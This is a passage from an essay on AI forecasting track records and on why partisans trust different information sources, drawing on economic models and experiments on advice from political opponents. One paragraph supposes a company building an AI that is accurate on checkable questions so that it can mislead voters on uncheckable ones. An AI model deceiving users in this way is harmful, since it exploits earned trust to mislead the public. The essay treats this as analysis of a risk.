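Copying market prices, as GPT-4.5 did, can't easily explain Cassi's score of 76.6, which is well above the 70.9 for submitting the price unchanged. Dominus calculated that even the price on the day the forecast was due would have scored only about 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% looked about right.

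But Cassi is unusual. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and only two beat it. Cassi's system was one of the two, though its lead might still be luck. The institute had singled it out beforehand, but it did so because the system was at the top of the leaderboard, where one would expect to find a lucky entry.

Bridgewater found better evidence that an AI can add information to a market's forecasts. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, its system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. That could not have happened if the system had only copied the price. This was a backtest, so leaked answers may have helped the system, although Bridgewater checked for them.

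Good Judgment can point to cases where its human forecasters beat the market. In September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of an interest-rate cut by the US Federal Reserve at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. In a Financial Times backtest, an AI only matched the market on such decisions, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

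Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, with one race still undecided. The superforecasters gave the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan better chances than the market did, and all four won, so a bias toward Democrats would also have improved their score. Good Judgment didn't include an AI in this comparison.

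### What the record does not cover

Most of the record concerns events a few months away. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. About half of ForecastBench's market questions were also close to settled when the AIs answered them, with prices within five points of 0% or 100%. An AI could have an excellent record on such questions and still be poor at predicting how immigration will affect a country over several decades.

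There is less evidence on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if some other event or policy happens first, such as "If Congress repeals the tariff, will consumer prices rise by more than 3% next year?" Nobody can score the answer unless Congress repeals the tariff, so a record takes longer to build. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year ago. The AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea. Researchers told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that AIs were probably still behind top superforecasters. The researchers hope to have a better measurement in a few months.

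Even perfect conditional forecasts can give the wrong idea about a policy. Suppose that prices are equally likely to be rising fast or slowly when Congress considers repeal, and that the chances are as follows:

| Prices beforehand | Chance of repeal | Chance of inflation above 3% if repealed | Chance of inflation above 3% if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising fast | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Rising slowly | 20% | 20% | 30% |

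Repeal lowers the chance of high inflation by ten points in either case. But Congress mostly repeals the tariff when prices are already rising fast. The correct conditional forecasts are therefore

- if repealed: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%
- if kept: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

An AI that gave these two numbers would be perfectly calibrated, and a supporter of the tariff could quote them as proof that repeal causes inflation.

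One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each row of the table. Ten yes-or-no background conditions instead of one would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Asking a human for that many forecasts would be absurd, but asking an AI might only cost more money. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works. The method would fail if the forecaster left out a condition that mattered.

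Nobody can replay history to see what would have happened without the repeal, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, play on many times, and check an AI's causal forecasts against what the change actually did. This should at least show whether AIs can tell a causal question from a conditional one, although the game is much simpler than an economy.

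AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. This gives some support to Alexander's excuse for ignoring the forecasts about a treaty between the United States and China, though forecasters could underestimate what AI can do in mathematics without underestimating what two governments can agree on.

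## Why do opposed groups trust different sources, and what changes when outcomes are known?

Accurate forecasts won't earn an AI the trust of political opponents if they judge it the way they judge newspapers. Among US Democrats, 49% trust the New York Times and 47% trust the Associated Press, compared with 16% of Republicans for each, according to Pew figures reproduced by Ad Fontes Media (2025). Credentials do little to close such gaps. Mertcan Güngör of UC Irvine led experiments with more than 2,400 people and found that an expert's credentials counted for less once participants knew the expert's politics.

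*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that even a small bias can lead opposed groups to trust different sources. The people in the model learn rationally from everything they read, apart from one small error about themselves, yet they end up with opposite views about which sources are accurate. More news doesn't correct these views, because people never find out who was right.

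### Judging a source by your own opinions

In the model, each period brings a new factual issue, such as how well masks stop a disease or how much fraud there was in an election. The truth is a number, ω. Conservatives argue for the value r, and liberals argue for −r. A person sees a news source's report, s, and also forms a rough estimate of their own, x, from logic, memory or direct experience, such as noticing prices in the shops. The person never learns the true value of ω.

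Four correlations describe the person and the source:

| | Accuracy (correlation with the truth) | Bias (correlation with the conservative position) |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own reasoning | a | b |
| The source | α | β |

A negative bias is a liberal one. The truth itself favours neither side on average. With everything measured on the same scale,

x = aω + br + noise

s = αω + βr + noise.

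The person's only error is being certain that b is zero. They may know that their reasoning is poor, but they think their mistakes are random rather than political. This assumption is realistic because psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate their own biases.

Judging the news by your own opinions can be reasonable, because you have to start from something. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that someone who trusted no standard more than any other could never work out which sources were accurate. Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, likewise conclude that a rational listener has to base judgements of credibility on some shared knowledge. Even very poor reasoning will reveal each source's true accuracy after enough issues, as long as it is unbiased, because the random mistakes average out.

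The simplest version of the model assumes that the person knows a, but doesn't know which position each party takes on an issue. Over many issues, the person learns how closely the source agrees with them. Since the truth, the party position and the noise are all independent,

correlation of x and s = aα + bβ.

The person thinks that b is zero, and so expects this correlation to equal a times the source's accuracy. To find the accuracy, they divide by a:

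perceived accuracy = (aα + bβ) / a = α + (b/a)β.

The term (b/a)β is the error in the person's trust. It is zero if either the person or the source is unbiased. Otherwise its size depends on b/a, so a small bias causes the most error in people whose reasoning is weak. They expect even a perfect source to agree with them only slightly more often than chance, so they take a little extra agreement as a sign of great accuracy.

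### A worked example

Take a conservative with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the truth accounts for 4% of the variation in this person's conclusions and the party position for 1%. The rest is noise. Few people would call that a strong bias, but b/a is 0.5. A liberal with the opposite bias has b = −0.1. They judge three sources:

| Source | True accuracy (α) | True bias (β) | Accuracy perceived by the conservative | Accuracy perceived by the liberal |
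|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Conservative | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Liberal | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The conservative can't tell the neutral source from the conservative one, although the truth accounts for 64% of the variation in the neutral source's reports and 16% in the conservative source's. The liberal source looks worthless to the conservative, even though it is exactly as accurate as the conservative source. If the bias were slightly larger, at 0.12, the conservative would rate the conservative source at 0.88 and prefer it to the neutral one.

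If each person follows the source from their own side, their beliefs will have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.48, assuming the two sources' random errors are unrelated. When one person thinks a problem is serious, the other will tend to think it is minor. If both followed the neutral source, they would agree.

People who know where the parties stand make a further mistake. The conservative notices that their own conclusions lean towards the conservative position. Since they take those conclusions to be unbiased, they infer that conservatives are usually closer to the truth, and put the correlation between the conservative position and the truth at b/a, or 0.5. Its real value is zero. They then misjudge the bias of the sources too:

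perceived bias = (β − (b/a) × perceived accuracy) / √(1 − (b/a)²).

For the neutral source this is (0 − 0.4) / 0.87 = −0.46, and for the conservative source it is (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.87 = 0.46. The neutral source therefore looks as far left as the conservative source looks right. The liberal makes the opposite mistake, so an AI with no partisan tilt could look hostile to both sides.

Reading more widely may not help. Someone who follows several sources can weight them to suit their own bias, and Gentzkow and colleagues find that this sometimes increases disagreement. Competition can also make things worse. If the two sides are equally large and there is only one outlet, it earns the most by being accurate and neutral. If other outlets can enter cheaply, some choose whatever bias their audience will trust most. The single AI that Scott Alexander hopes everybody will consult resembles the single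 outlet. A market with many AI companies might produce partisan advisers, at least if users judge advisers by how often they agree with them.

The model doesn't fully explain American distrust because its two sides are symmetric, whereas Republicans in the Pew figures trust few sources of any kind. Only 14% of them trust the Daily Wire and 10% trust Breitbart, though both outlets are conservative.

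### When outcomes are known

Gentzkow and colleagues never let anyone in their model see the truth. Verifiable forecasts would, so what follows is an extension of the model and not one of its published results. Suppose that both people learn the value of ω after each report. They can then compare the source with the truth directly:

perceived accuracy = correlation of s and ω = α.

This formula doesn't contain a or b, so the conservative and the liberal both arrive at 0.8 for the neutral source and 0.4 for each partisan one. Each halves their rating of their own side's source to 0.4 and raises their rating of the other side's from 0 to 0.4.

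Knowing the outcomes corrects people's trust in a source even if they never admit to a bias. In the model, people think that a source agrees with their reasoning only because both follow the truth, so once they know the truth, they have no reason to judge the source by their own opinion. If they also scored their own guesses, they would find that their accuracy was 0.2 and that their errors leaned to one side, but their trust in the source would be correct even if they never did this.

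People also learn faster from known outcomes. The standard error of a correlation ρ measured on n issues is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√n. After 100 issues, someone who judges the conservative source by their own reasoning has a standard error of about 0.1 on the correlation. Dividing by a = 0.2 gives a standard error of almost 0.5 on the perceived accuracy, which is too large to tell a good source from a worthless one. With 100 known outcomes, the standard error is 0.08. On these numbers, one known outcome gives as much information as about 34 unsettled issues. But most people have heard far more unsettled arguments than they have seen settled forecasts, and if they pool the two kinds of evidence, it could take many outcomes to outweigh their old impressions.

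### What the extension assumes

Known outcomes correct people's trust only if both sides treat them as facts, and not as reports from one more slanted source. This is harder with a price index than with an eclipse, because a statistical agency is a source too, and people may judge it by their own opinions. Suppose an agency always reports the truth (α = 1, β = 0). The conservative in the example knows the party positions and notices that the agency's figures favour their side less often than their own reasoning does. In a version of the model where people are unsure how well they reason, the conservative explains this by deciding that they reason better than they had thought. The smallest revision that fits the evidence raises a from 0.2 to 0.22. The conservative then estimates the agency's accuracy at 0.89 and its liberal bias at 0.45.

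A mistaken view of the agency would also affect the AI. In Hu, Kovach and Li (2023), in *Learning News Bias*, people use familiar sources as yardsticks for unfamiliar ones. Each report is the truth plus a constant bias plus noise, and people are certain of wrong values for the biases of the familiar sources. If there is one such yardstick, they misjudge every new source by

(mistake about the yardstick) × ν / (1 + ν),

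where ν is the variance of the truth divided by the variance of the yardstick's noise. Suppose a voter wrongly believes that the agency understates inflation by one percentage point, and that ν is 4. The voter will come to believe that a perfectly unbiased AI understates inflation by 0.8 points. A more precise agency makes this worse, because the voter relies on it more. The AI's own accuracy doesn't enter the formula, so its developer could not remove the voter's mistake by improving the forecasts.

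People also have to pay attention to the outcomes and act on them. In an experiment reported in *The Expert and The Charlatan* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2020), most participants preferred an adviser designed to share common mistakes over a more accurate one. Telling them the correct answers changed this preference only slowly and partially. Rational learners like those in the model would have done better.

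Finally, the settled questions have to be of the same kind as the unsettled ones. In the model, each source is equally accurate on all subjects, but a real source might be accurate about next month's prices and slanted about the effects of immigration. Outcomes would then correct people's trust in its price forecasts, but people would still judge its claims about immigration by their own opinions.

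A dishonest adviser could exploit this difference. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) studies a sender who wants people to take the wrong action and so sends the messages an honest sender would have sent if the facts had been different. People can receive infinitely many of these messages and still disagree about the facts, and being able to check the messages does not limit the deception. An AI company that wanted to mislead voters about tariffs would presumably make its AI accurate about anything voters could check.

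### Doubts about how reliable the evidence is

People who reason without bias can also disagree forever. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, consider two people who see the same endless series of signals about a question but never learn the answer. In the tariff case, the signals could be studies of whether the tariff raised prices. Suppose the Republican starts out thinking there is a one-third chance that it did, and the Democrat a two-thirds chance. If both know that studies are right 70% of the time, they will end up agreeing. When about 70% of the studies find that the tariff raised prices, both will be practically certain that it did.

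Now suppose the Republican is almost sure that studies are right very close to 70% of the time, while the Democrat is almost sure the figure is very close to 75%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the studies are uninformative. Then 75% of the studies find a price increase. The Democrat expected this result if the tariff raised prices, and is now convinced that it did. The Republican thought this result was practically impossible if the studies were informative, so the Republican decides they are uninformative and stays at one-third. If the figure had been 70%, the Republican would have been convinced and the Democrat would have stayed at two-thirds. With any other figure, at least one of them ignores the studies, and their beliefs end up at least about a third apart.

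Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even arbitrarily small doubts about how to interpret evidence can prevent agreement. Whether they do depends largely on how likely people think extreme surprises are. When doubts are small, beliefs can also stay close together for a long time before they separate, and few people would dismiss a whole literature because 75% of studies agreed instead of 70%. These limits make the model a less convincing explanation of today's partisan distrust than biased reasoning.

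It does capture a familiar reaction, though. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country will suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere they look, they will suspect their instruments. People might likewise suspect an AI with an impossibly good record, especially if they disliked its answers.

If the two voters could learn for certain whether the tariff had raised prices, their dispute would end. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) includes a proof that people with different starting beliefs both expect to agree completely after seeing fully informative evidence. Nobody can give the voters such evidence about the tariff. But suppose they both accept what happened after a hundred earlier tariffs, and studies of those tariffs were right 75% of the time. The Republican would have no more reason than the other voter to find the 75% figure suspicious,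 and both could draw the same conclusion from the new studies.

Forecasts of the next inflation figure would not settle the matter in this way. The two people in this model come to agree completely about which signals they will see, but still disagree about the underlying question. Likewise, our two voters could both rely on an AI's inflation forecasts while one blames the tariff and the other blames something else.

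### Using the same evidence twice

Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, trace lasting distrust to a mistake they call pre-screening. A person who pre-screens counts an expert's statement twice, first to judge how credible the expert is and then, using that judgment, to decide how much weight to give the same statement.

In this illustration, the Republican thinks there is a 20% chance that the tariff raised prices, and the Democrat thinks there is an 80% chance. Both think the AI is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. The AI answers that the tariff did raise prices. A Republican who updates correctly lowers the chance that the AI is an expert from 50% to 34%, and raises the chance that the tariff raised prices from 20% to 37%. A Republican who pre-screens first lowers the chance that the AI is an expert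 to 34%, then uses that lower figure to weigh the same answer, and reaches only 30% for the tariff.

| Belief that the tariff raised prices | Republican | Democrat | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 20.0% | 80.0% | 60.0 |
| After it, updating correctly | 36.8% | 90.3% | 53.5 |
| After it, with pre-screening | 30.5% | 91.9% | 61.4 |
| After it, with pre-screening, if nine of the AI's ten earlier forecasts were right | 65.0% | 97.1% | 32.1 |

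Both voters heard the same answer, and pre-screening turned a modest step towards agreement into a small step away from it.

The last row of the table shows the effect of known outcomes. If both voters accept that the AI got nine of ten earlier questions right, each should think it about 97.5% likely to be an expert, whatever they believe about tariffs. An unwelcome answer can't lower that estimate much. The Republican still pre-screens, but the mistake now makes a difference of only about two points, compared with six before. The remaining gap comes almost entirely from the voters' different starting beliefs, and more evidence would shrink it.

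In this calculation the voters saw the AI's record before they heard its answer about the tariff, and the order may matter a good deal. Hsiaw and Cheng find that first impressions create lasting disagreement, even among people who start with the same beliefs and receive the same information. In an earlier version of their paper, they say they expect that too little trust is hard to undo. A few correct forecasts would repair a bad first impression in the example above, but a Republican who first encountered the AI through its answer on tariffs might never look at those forecasts.

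## Do people follow an accurate source from the other political side?

People take advice from accurate political opponents, but less than they should. In experiments, Americans tend to overrate the skill of people who share their politics, even at tasks unrelated to politics. Researchers disagree about whether correcting this mistake is enough to change whom people listen to.

### Learning who is good at sorting shapes

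*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people would notice that a political opponent was good at a task unrelated to politics. Participants had to decide whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a made-up category. They expected to work out the rule by trial and error, but the researchers had labelled half the shapes as blaps at random. Participants therefore got only about half their answers right and had good reason to want help.

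They could get it from four other players, which were really computer programs represented by photos of animals. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80% of political statements, such as the claim that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. The other two agreed on only 20%. In each pair, one program was right on about 80% of the shapes and the other on about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

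Participants first answered 20 shape questions and 20 political ones alongside each program. After each shape, they saw the program's answer and whether it was right. Twenty answers is a short record, but guessing would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time, so anyone who kept count could have identified the accurate programs.

In the second stage, participants judged 120 new shapes. For each one, they made a guess, chose which of two programs to hear from, and could then change their answer. Participants expected a bonus of $2.50 to $7.50 depending on their performance, so they had a reason to consult the best source, though everyone who finished actually got $5. The table gives the results for the first experiment (97 participants) and then the replication (101 participants).

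| Source | Rated skill at shapes (0–100) | Share of consultations | Participant changed answer when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% | 62% / 58% |
| Like-minded, guessing | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% | 57% / 45% |
| Opponent, accurate | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% | 58% / 52% |
| Opponent, guessing | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% | 42% / 41% |

Someone who cared only about accuracy would have consulted each accurate source about 42% of the time and each guesser about 8%, but participants' choices were far from these rates. A 30-point difference in real accuracy raised a source's rating by only 4 to 7 points, while political agreement, which was unrelated to accuracy, raised it by 9 to 13 points.

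In the first experiment, participants consulted the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate opponent. In the replication, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). But in both experiments, participants rated the like-minded guesser as significantly more skilled than the accurate opponent.

The last column is more encouraging, because participants who heard from the accurate opponent changed their answers at least as often as those who heard from the like-minded guesser. But participants chose whom to hear from, so those who consulted the opponent probably already thought well of it.

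Using a statistical model, Marks and colleagues also found that the mistaken skill ratings accounted for part of political agreement's effect on whom people consulted and all of its effect on whose answers they adopted. So participants mostly seem to have been looking for the best source, but politics distorted their judgment of which source that was. In the extended model of Gentzkow and colleagues, knowing the outcomes removes this distortion, but these participants saw the outcome every time and the distortion remained.

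However, the experiment may exaggerate the problem, because its results describe only people who had kept track of the sources' politics. Participants went on to the second stage only if they could say which programs shared their politics, and 57 of 154 failed this test in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the replication. People who paid less attention to politics might have judged skill better, or they might have paid less attention to skill too.

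### Advice from voters on the other side

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, did not let participants choose their adviser, which avoids self-selection. In early 2021, they asked 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans to rate the truth of ten nonpolitical headlines from 1 to 7. One was about a cardiologist who advised against the keto diet. Participants then saw the rating of an adviser, identified as either a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump or a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden, and could revise their own. The advice was the same in both cases and matched the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, so participants were always right to follow it.

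The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice with the formula

(distance before − distance after) / (distance before + 1).

Someone who started two points away and moved all the way would score 0.67. Democrats scored about 0.08 lower with a Republican adviser than with a Democratic one. That gap is small on this scale, but Democrats didn't move much for either adviser. When little money was at stake, they moved 69% less for a Republican adviser than for a Democratic one. For Republicans, the gap in scores was only about 0.01 and not statistically significant.

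Democrats might have ignored Republican advice because they disliked taking it, or because they thought it was worse. To find out, Zhang and Rand varied the maximum bonus for the final rating between one cent and $10. If dislike were the reason, the gap should have shrunk when more money was at stake, but it stayed about the same. Democrats also said that their own party had probably done better on the task, and offering $10 for an accurate answer didn't change this belief either. The belief was wrong, since both parties missed the fact-checkers' rating by an average of 2.05 points. Zhang and Rand acknowledge that $10 may have been too little to overcome a strong dislike.

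The researchers then told participants that one party had been more accurate in 17 of 20 head-to-head comparisons. When the feedback favoured the other party, people's estimate of the chance that it had done better rose by about 19 percentage points. When it favoured their own party, the estimate for that party rose by about 12 points. People clearly didn't dismiss the unwelcome feedback, but the larger shift doesn't show that they found it more convincing, because people with a low opinion of their opponents have more room to move towards them.

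Zhang and Rand selected those 20 comparisons from a set of 100, and told other participants that the opposite party had won 17 of 20. Random samples of the same 100 comparisons could hardly have produced both results. If the 20 had been a random sample, 17 wins would have made it almost certain which party was ahead, and a shift of 19 points would have been much too small. Because they were selected, a suspicious participant would have been right to discount the feedback, just as voters should discount an AI company's selection of its best forecasts.

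### Is it enough to correct the mistake?

These two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, people appear to follow whoever they think is more skilled, and they tend to overrate their own side. The main difference is how participants learned about accuracy. In the shape experiment, they had to keep track of four sources' answers and opinions while searching for a rule that didn't exist. In the headline experiment, they read a single sentence summarizing the adviser's accuracy. The shape experiment also repeatedly reminded people of each source's political opinions, whereas the headline experiment gave only the adviser's party and vote.

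When politics isn't involved, people can learn which adviser is accurate by seeing outcomes one at a time. In one experiment in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, 31 people did a task about dates and could consult either an accurate adviser or one who tended to agree with them. When they were told the right answers, they chose the accurate adviser about 83% of the time. In a similar experiment without the answers, people chose each adviser about half the time.

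All this suggests a clear summary of an AI's record would help opponents recognise its accuracy. But people may recognise that a source is accurate and still not follow it, and Zhang and Rand didn't test whether people took more advice from counter-partisans after the feedback.

*Group Identity and Belief Formation* (Bauer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did measure behaviour, and its results are less hopeful. At about the same time as the headline experiment, 740 Americans guessed in a game whether a hidden cup was green or yellow. The green cup held two green marbles and one yellow one, and the yellow cup held the reverse. Before guessing, each participant saw either a marble drawn from the cup or the guess of an earlier player who had seen such a marble. Participants could spend some of a 40-cent budget to raise their chance of seeing the marble.

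The researchers told half the participants that Democrats and Republicans had both guessed correctly 67% of the time. A single marble also points to the right cup 67% of the time, so these participants had no reason to pay to avoid a guess from either party. The table shows how much of their budget people spent to avoid guesses.

| Whose guess they might see | Not told about accuracy | Told that both parties were equally accurate |
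|---|---|---|
| A co-partisan's | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| A counter-partisan's | 14.9% | 13.7% |

The information about accuracy almost eliminated spending to avoid co-partisans' guesses but hardly changed spending to avoid opponents' guesses. In another part of the game, participants saw a marble and two earlier guesses. They gave about a third more weight to co-partisans' guesses than to opponents', and the information didn't significantly change this.

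Bauer and colleagues conclude that people care who information comes from, apart from how useful it is. This was most true of participants who also favoured their own group when dividing money between strangers, even when the researchers had assigned the groups at random. This looks like the kind of dislike that Zhang and Rand did not find.

| Experiment | How people learned about accuracy | How they learned about politics | What the researchers measured | Result |
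|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 20 answers from each source, one at a time | Opinions mixed in with the shapes | Rated skill, consultations and changed answers | People underrated opponents and consulted them too little |
| Zhang and Rand | A summary of 20 comparisons | Party and 2020 vote | Belief about which party did better | Belief moved 19 points towards opponents |
| Bauer and colleagues | One figure, the same for both parties | Party | Spending to avoid a guess, and weight given to guesses | Little change in how people treated opponents |

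The dislike may not be very strong, though, since people spent only six cents (14.9% of 40 cents). If both sides are equally accurate, people lose little by favouring their own. An AI with a much better record than the alternatives would give them more reason to listen, but none of these experiments tested whether they would take its advice.

Removing the sources' names may also help. Just before the 2020 election, the same researchers let people pay to avoid reading a summary of news from outlets on the other side. Participants spent 14.9% of a $3 budget when the summary named its sources and 7.4% when it didn't. The summaries were otherwise identical, so about half of the avoidance was a response to the names.

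### Forecasts and polls

Political questions give people another reason to reject a source, because they may not want its answer to be true. In *Partisan biases in social information use*, Molleman, Gradassi and colleagues (2021) separated this reason from dislike of the source. In the week before the 2020 US election, 116 Democrats and 105 Republicans forecast the vote in 20 states. After each forecast, they saw one from an earlier Democratic or Republican participant, usually 15 to 18 percentage points away from their own, and could revise theirs. The researchers paid them for accuracy.

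On average, people moved 29% of the way towards the other forecast, or about five percentage points. They moved further when it came from someone in their own party and when it was better news for that party. But the effect of the source's party was small. It changed Republicans' average adjustment by 3.3% of the distance between the two forecasts, or about half a percentage point of the vote. The effect among Democrats was even smaller and not statistically significant.

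Republicans showed the bias in this experiment, while Democrats showed it in the headline experiment. The Republican result came from an exploratory analysis of a much smaller sample, so it may not be reliable. Or each party may distrust the other on different subjects. Either way, these experiments give little support to the idea that only one party has this bias.

Partisanship has a larger effect on how people judge opinion polls. In *All the Best Polls Agree with Me*, Madson and Hillygus (2019) showed supporters of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump one of two polls in October 2016. When the poll had Clinton ahead by 51% to 42%, her supporters rated it about three points more credible than Trump's supporters did, on a 13-point scale. When it had her ahead by only 47% to 46%, there was no significant difference. Trump's supporters had some reason to doubt the first poll, because it gave Clinton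 a nine-point lead when most polls had her ahead by three to seven points. The researchers didn't show anyone a poll with a large Trump lead.

In their other experiment, in April 2017, participants saw a poll on whether immigrants from Muslim countries should have to register with the government. Some saw a 61% to 34% majority in favour and others saw the same majority against. People whose side had the majority again found the poll more credible, by two to three points out of 13. All participants saw that the poll was by Gallup, one of the best-known American pollsters, so a familiar name didn't prevent the bias. Madson and Hillygus didn't tell participants how accurate Gallup had been in the past.

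People seem to show less partisan bias in judging polls when they can see evidence of the polls' quality. In *When Polls Disagree*, an experiment with a nationally representative sample before the 2016 election, people tended to believe polls that showed their candidate leading, but this bias shrank when the polls differed in objective signs of quality. More educated people were better at identifying the good poll, but the bias also shrank among less educated people. Michael Traugott, one of the researchers, gives a slightly more pessimistic account than the published result in the Center for Political Studies' *Voters agree with polls that favor their candidates*, saying that people judge polls by whether the results confirm what they already believe. The quality of a poll's methods is also only a rough substitute for a record of past accuracy.

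A forecast's content can also matter more than its source. In two experiments, Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025) gave people identical information about the likely outcome of the 2024 presidential election and attributed it to different sources. How much people changed their beliefs depended mainly on how surprising the information was, not on how credible the source was. If that holds more widely, a better reputation might do little to change how people react to a particular forecast.

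### When the source has other opinions

People ask the same AI about many subjects, so somebody who dislikes its answer about abortion may be less likely to believe it about trade. Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, found this effect with political speeches. Participants read a speech for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, and for some of them the speaker also took a position on abortion.

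When the speaker recommended joining the agreement, people who disagreed with the speaker about abortion were 13 percentage points less likely to support it than people who had read only the trade message. When the speaker recommended staying out, disagreeing with the speaker about abortion made people more than 20 points more likely to support joining. In some cases, people who disagreed about abortion ended up less favourable to the agreement than people who had read no message at all.

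Sharing the speaker's view on abortion did not make people more likely to accept the advice on trade. Bonomi points out that this is odd if people are just using that view to judge whether the speaker is trustworthy, since agreement should then raise their trust. A source that takes positions on such issues therefore loses some people without winning over the others.

The results don't seem to come from people guessing the speaker's party. The effect was at least as strong among people who belonged to neither party, and it was still about 11 points among abortion-rights supporters when the researcher described the source as nonpartisan. It disappeared when the two messages came from different sources. It also appeared with another pair of issues, where support for a tax proposal fell by 8 points among people who disagreed with the source about adoption by transgender people. However, disagreement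 about economic policy had no effect on how people responded to messages about social issues.

An AI might therefore keep more of its influence on economic questions if it avoids recommending policies on abortion. It is less clear whether a factual answer that merely sounds like one side's position would cause the same reaction, because these speakers were arguing for policies. Participants also did not know whether the speakers' past claims had been accurate.

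Trust in a source also doesn't fully translate into agreement with what it says. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.03 points out of 10 more than one from the other party, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Support for the technology rose by only 0.37 and 0.41 points, respectively. If a good track record had similar effects, an AI could gain a fair amount of trust and still change few minds about a contested claim.

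### Records on political questions

*Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) provides the best recent evidence that partisans can learn from a source's record. In three experiments, participants repeatedly received messages from sources on both political sides, along with outside feedback from which they could learn who was reliable. At first they gave more weight to their own side, especially if they felt strongly hostile to the other. With experience, this bias shrank or reversed, and participants on both sides came to rely more on the reliable sources, whichever side those were on.

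People learned just as well when the messages were political as when they were neutral, and paying them for accuracy made no difference. They learned less well when it was harder to tell how reliable a source was. This may help explain the poor learning in the shape experiment, where people had to keep track of four sources at once. People would probably also learn more easily from large, clear differences in accuracy, which an AI may struggle to show if other forecasters are nearly as good.

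*Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In two experiments, 735 people rated political headlines from a reliable and an unreliable source and received a fact-check after each rating. The paper concludes that features of the political setting make people more resistant to evidence and distort their judgement of which source is reliable. One possible reason for the difference is that people can reject a fact-checker's verdict on a political headline as biased. Many forecasts have outcomes that are harder to dispute, such as who won an election.

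*Disbelief in Polarized Societies*, a registered experiment, extends this largely American research to South Korea. The plan is to tell half the participants in each country that left-wing and right-wing voters differed by less than five percentage points in accuracy on a set of factual questions, then test whether this changes their beliefs, how they use information and how they feel about the other side.

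No published experiment appears to have shown people a source's past accuracy and then measured, by party, whether they believed the source on a contested claim that the experiment did not settle. In *Facts Over Partisanship*, people relied on accurate political opponents when judging political messages, but they could learn from feedback who had been right. The two voters will get no such feedback about the tariff.

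The shape experiment gives a small hint about whether a source's skill affects how similar people think it is to them. Marks and colleagues asked participants to rate that similarity out of 100. Participants rated the accurate like-minded source slightly higher than the like-minded guesser, at 81 against 77. They didn't rate the accurate opponent higher than the guessing opponent. Those scores were 29 and 33, a difference that could be due to chance. The replication had almost the same result. Political disagreement did, however, lower participants' opinion of a source's skill.

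## Why are weather services trusted by both parties, and does that trust extend to climate change?

The US National Weather Service publishes daily forecasts that people can check for themselves, and large majorities in both parties view it favourably. It may be the closest real example of a source that won over both parties by being right. *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* (Kiley and Cerda, 2025) reports an August 2025 Pew survey that asked 3,554 US adults about 16 federal agencies. The table shows the share of each party with a favourable opinion of six of them.

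| Agency | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| National Park Service | 78% | 79% |
| National Weather Service | 75% | 81% |
| Federal Reserve | 41% | 60% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 40% | 69% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 68% | 26% |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | 72% | 13% |

People sound more cautious when pollsters ask whether they have confidence in an agency than when pollsters ask whether they like it. According to AP, about 40% of adults in a June 2025 AP-NORC poll were extremely or very confident in the Weather Service or their local forecaster, and roughly another 40% were somewhat confident. AP reports these figures for all adults together, so they don't show whether the parties differ.

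The parties do differ in how much they trust scientists in general. Smith's *The Earth keeps getting hotter* reports that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans told Pew in October 2025 that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The gap is 25 points, compared with six for the Weather Service. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but many Republicans seem to trust weather forecasters more than they trust scientists in general.

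### Why both parties might trust it

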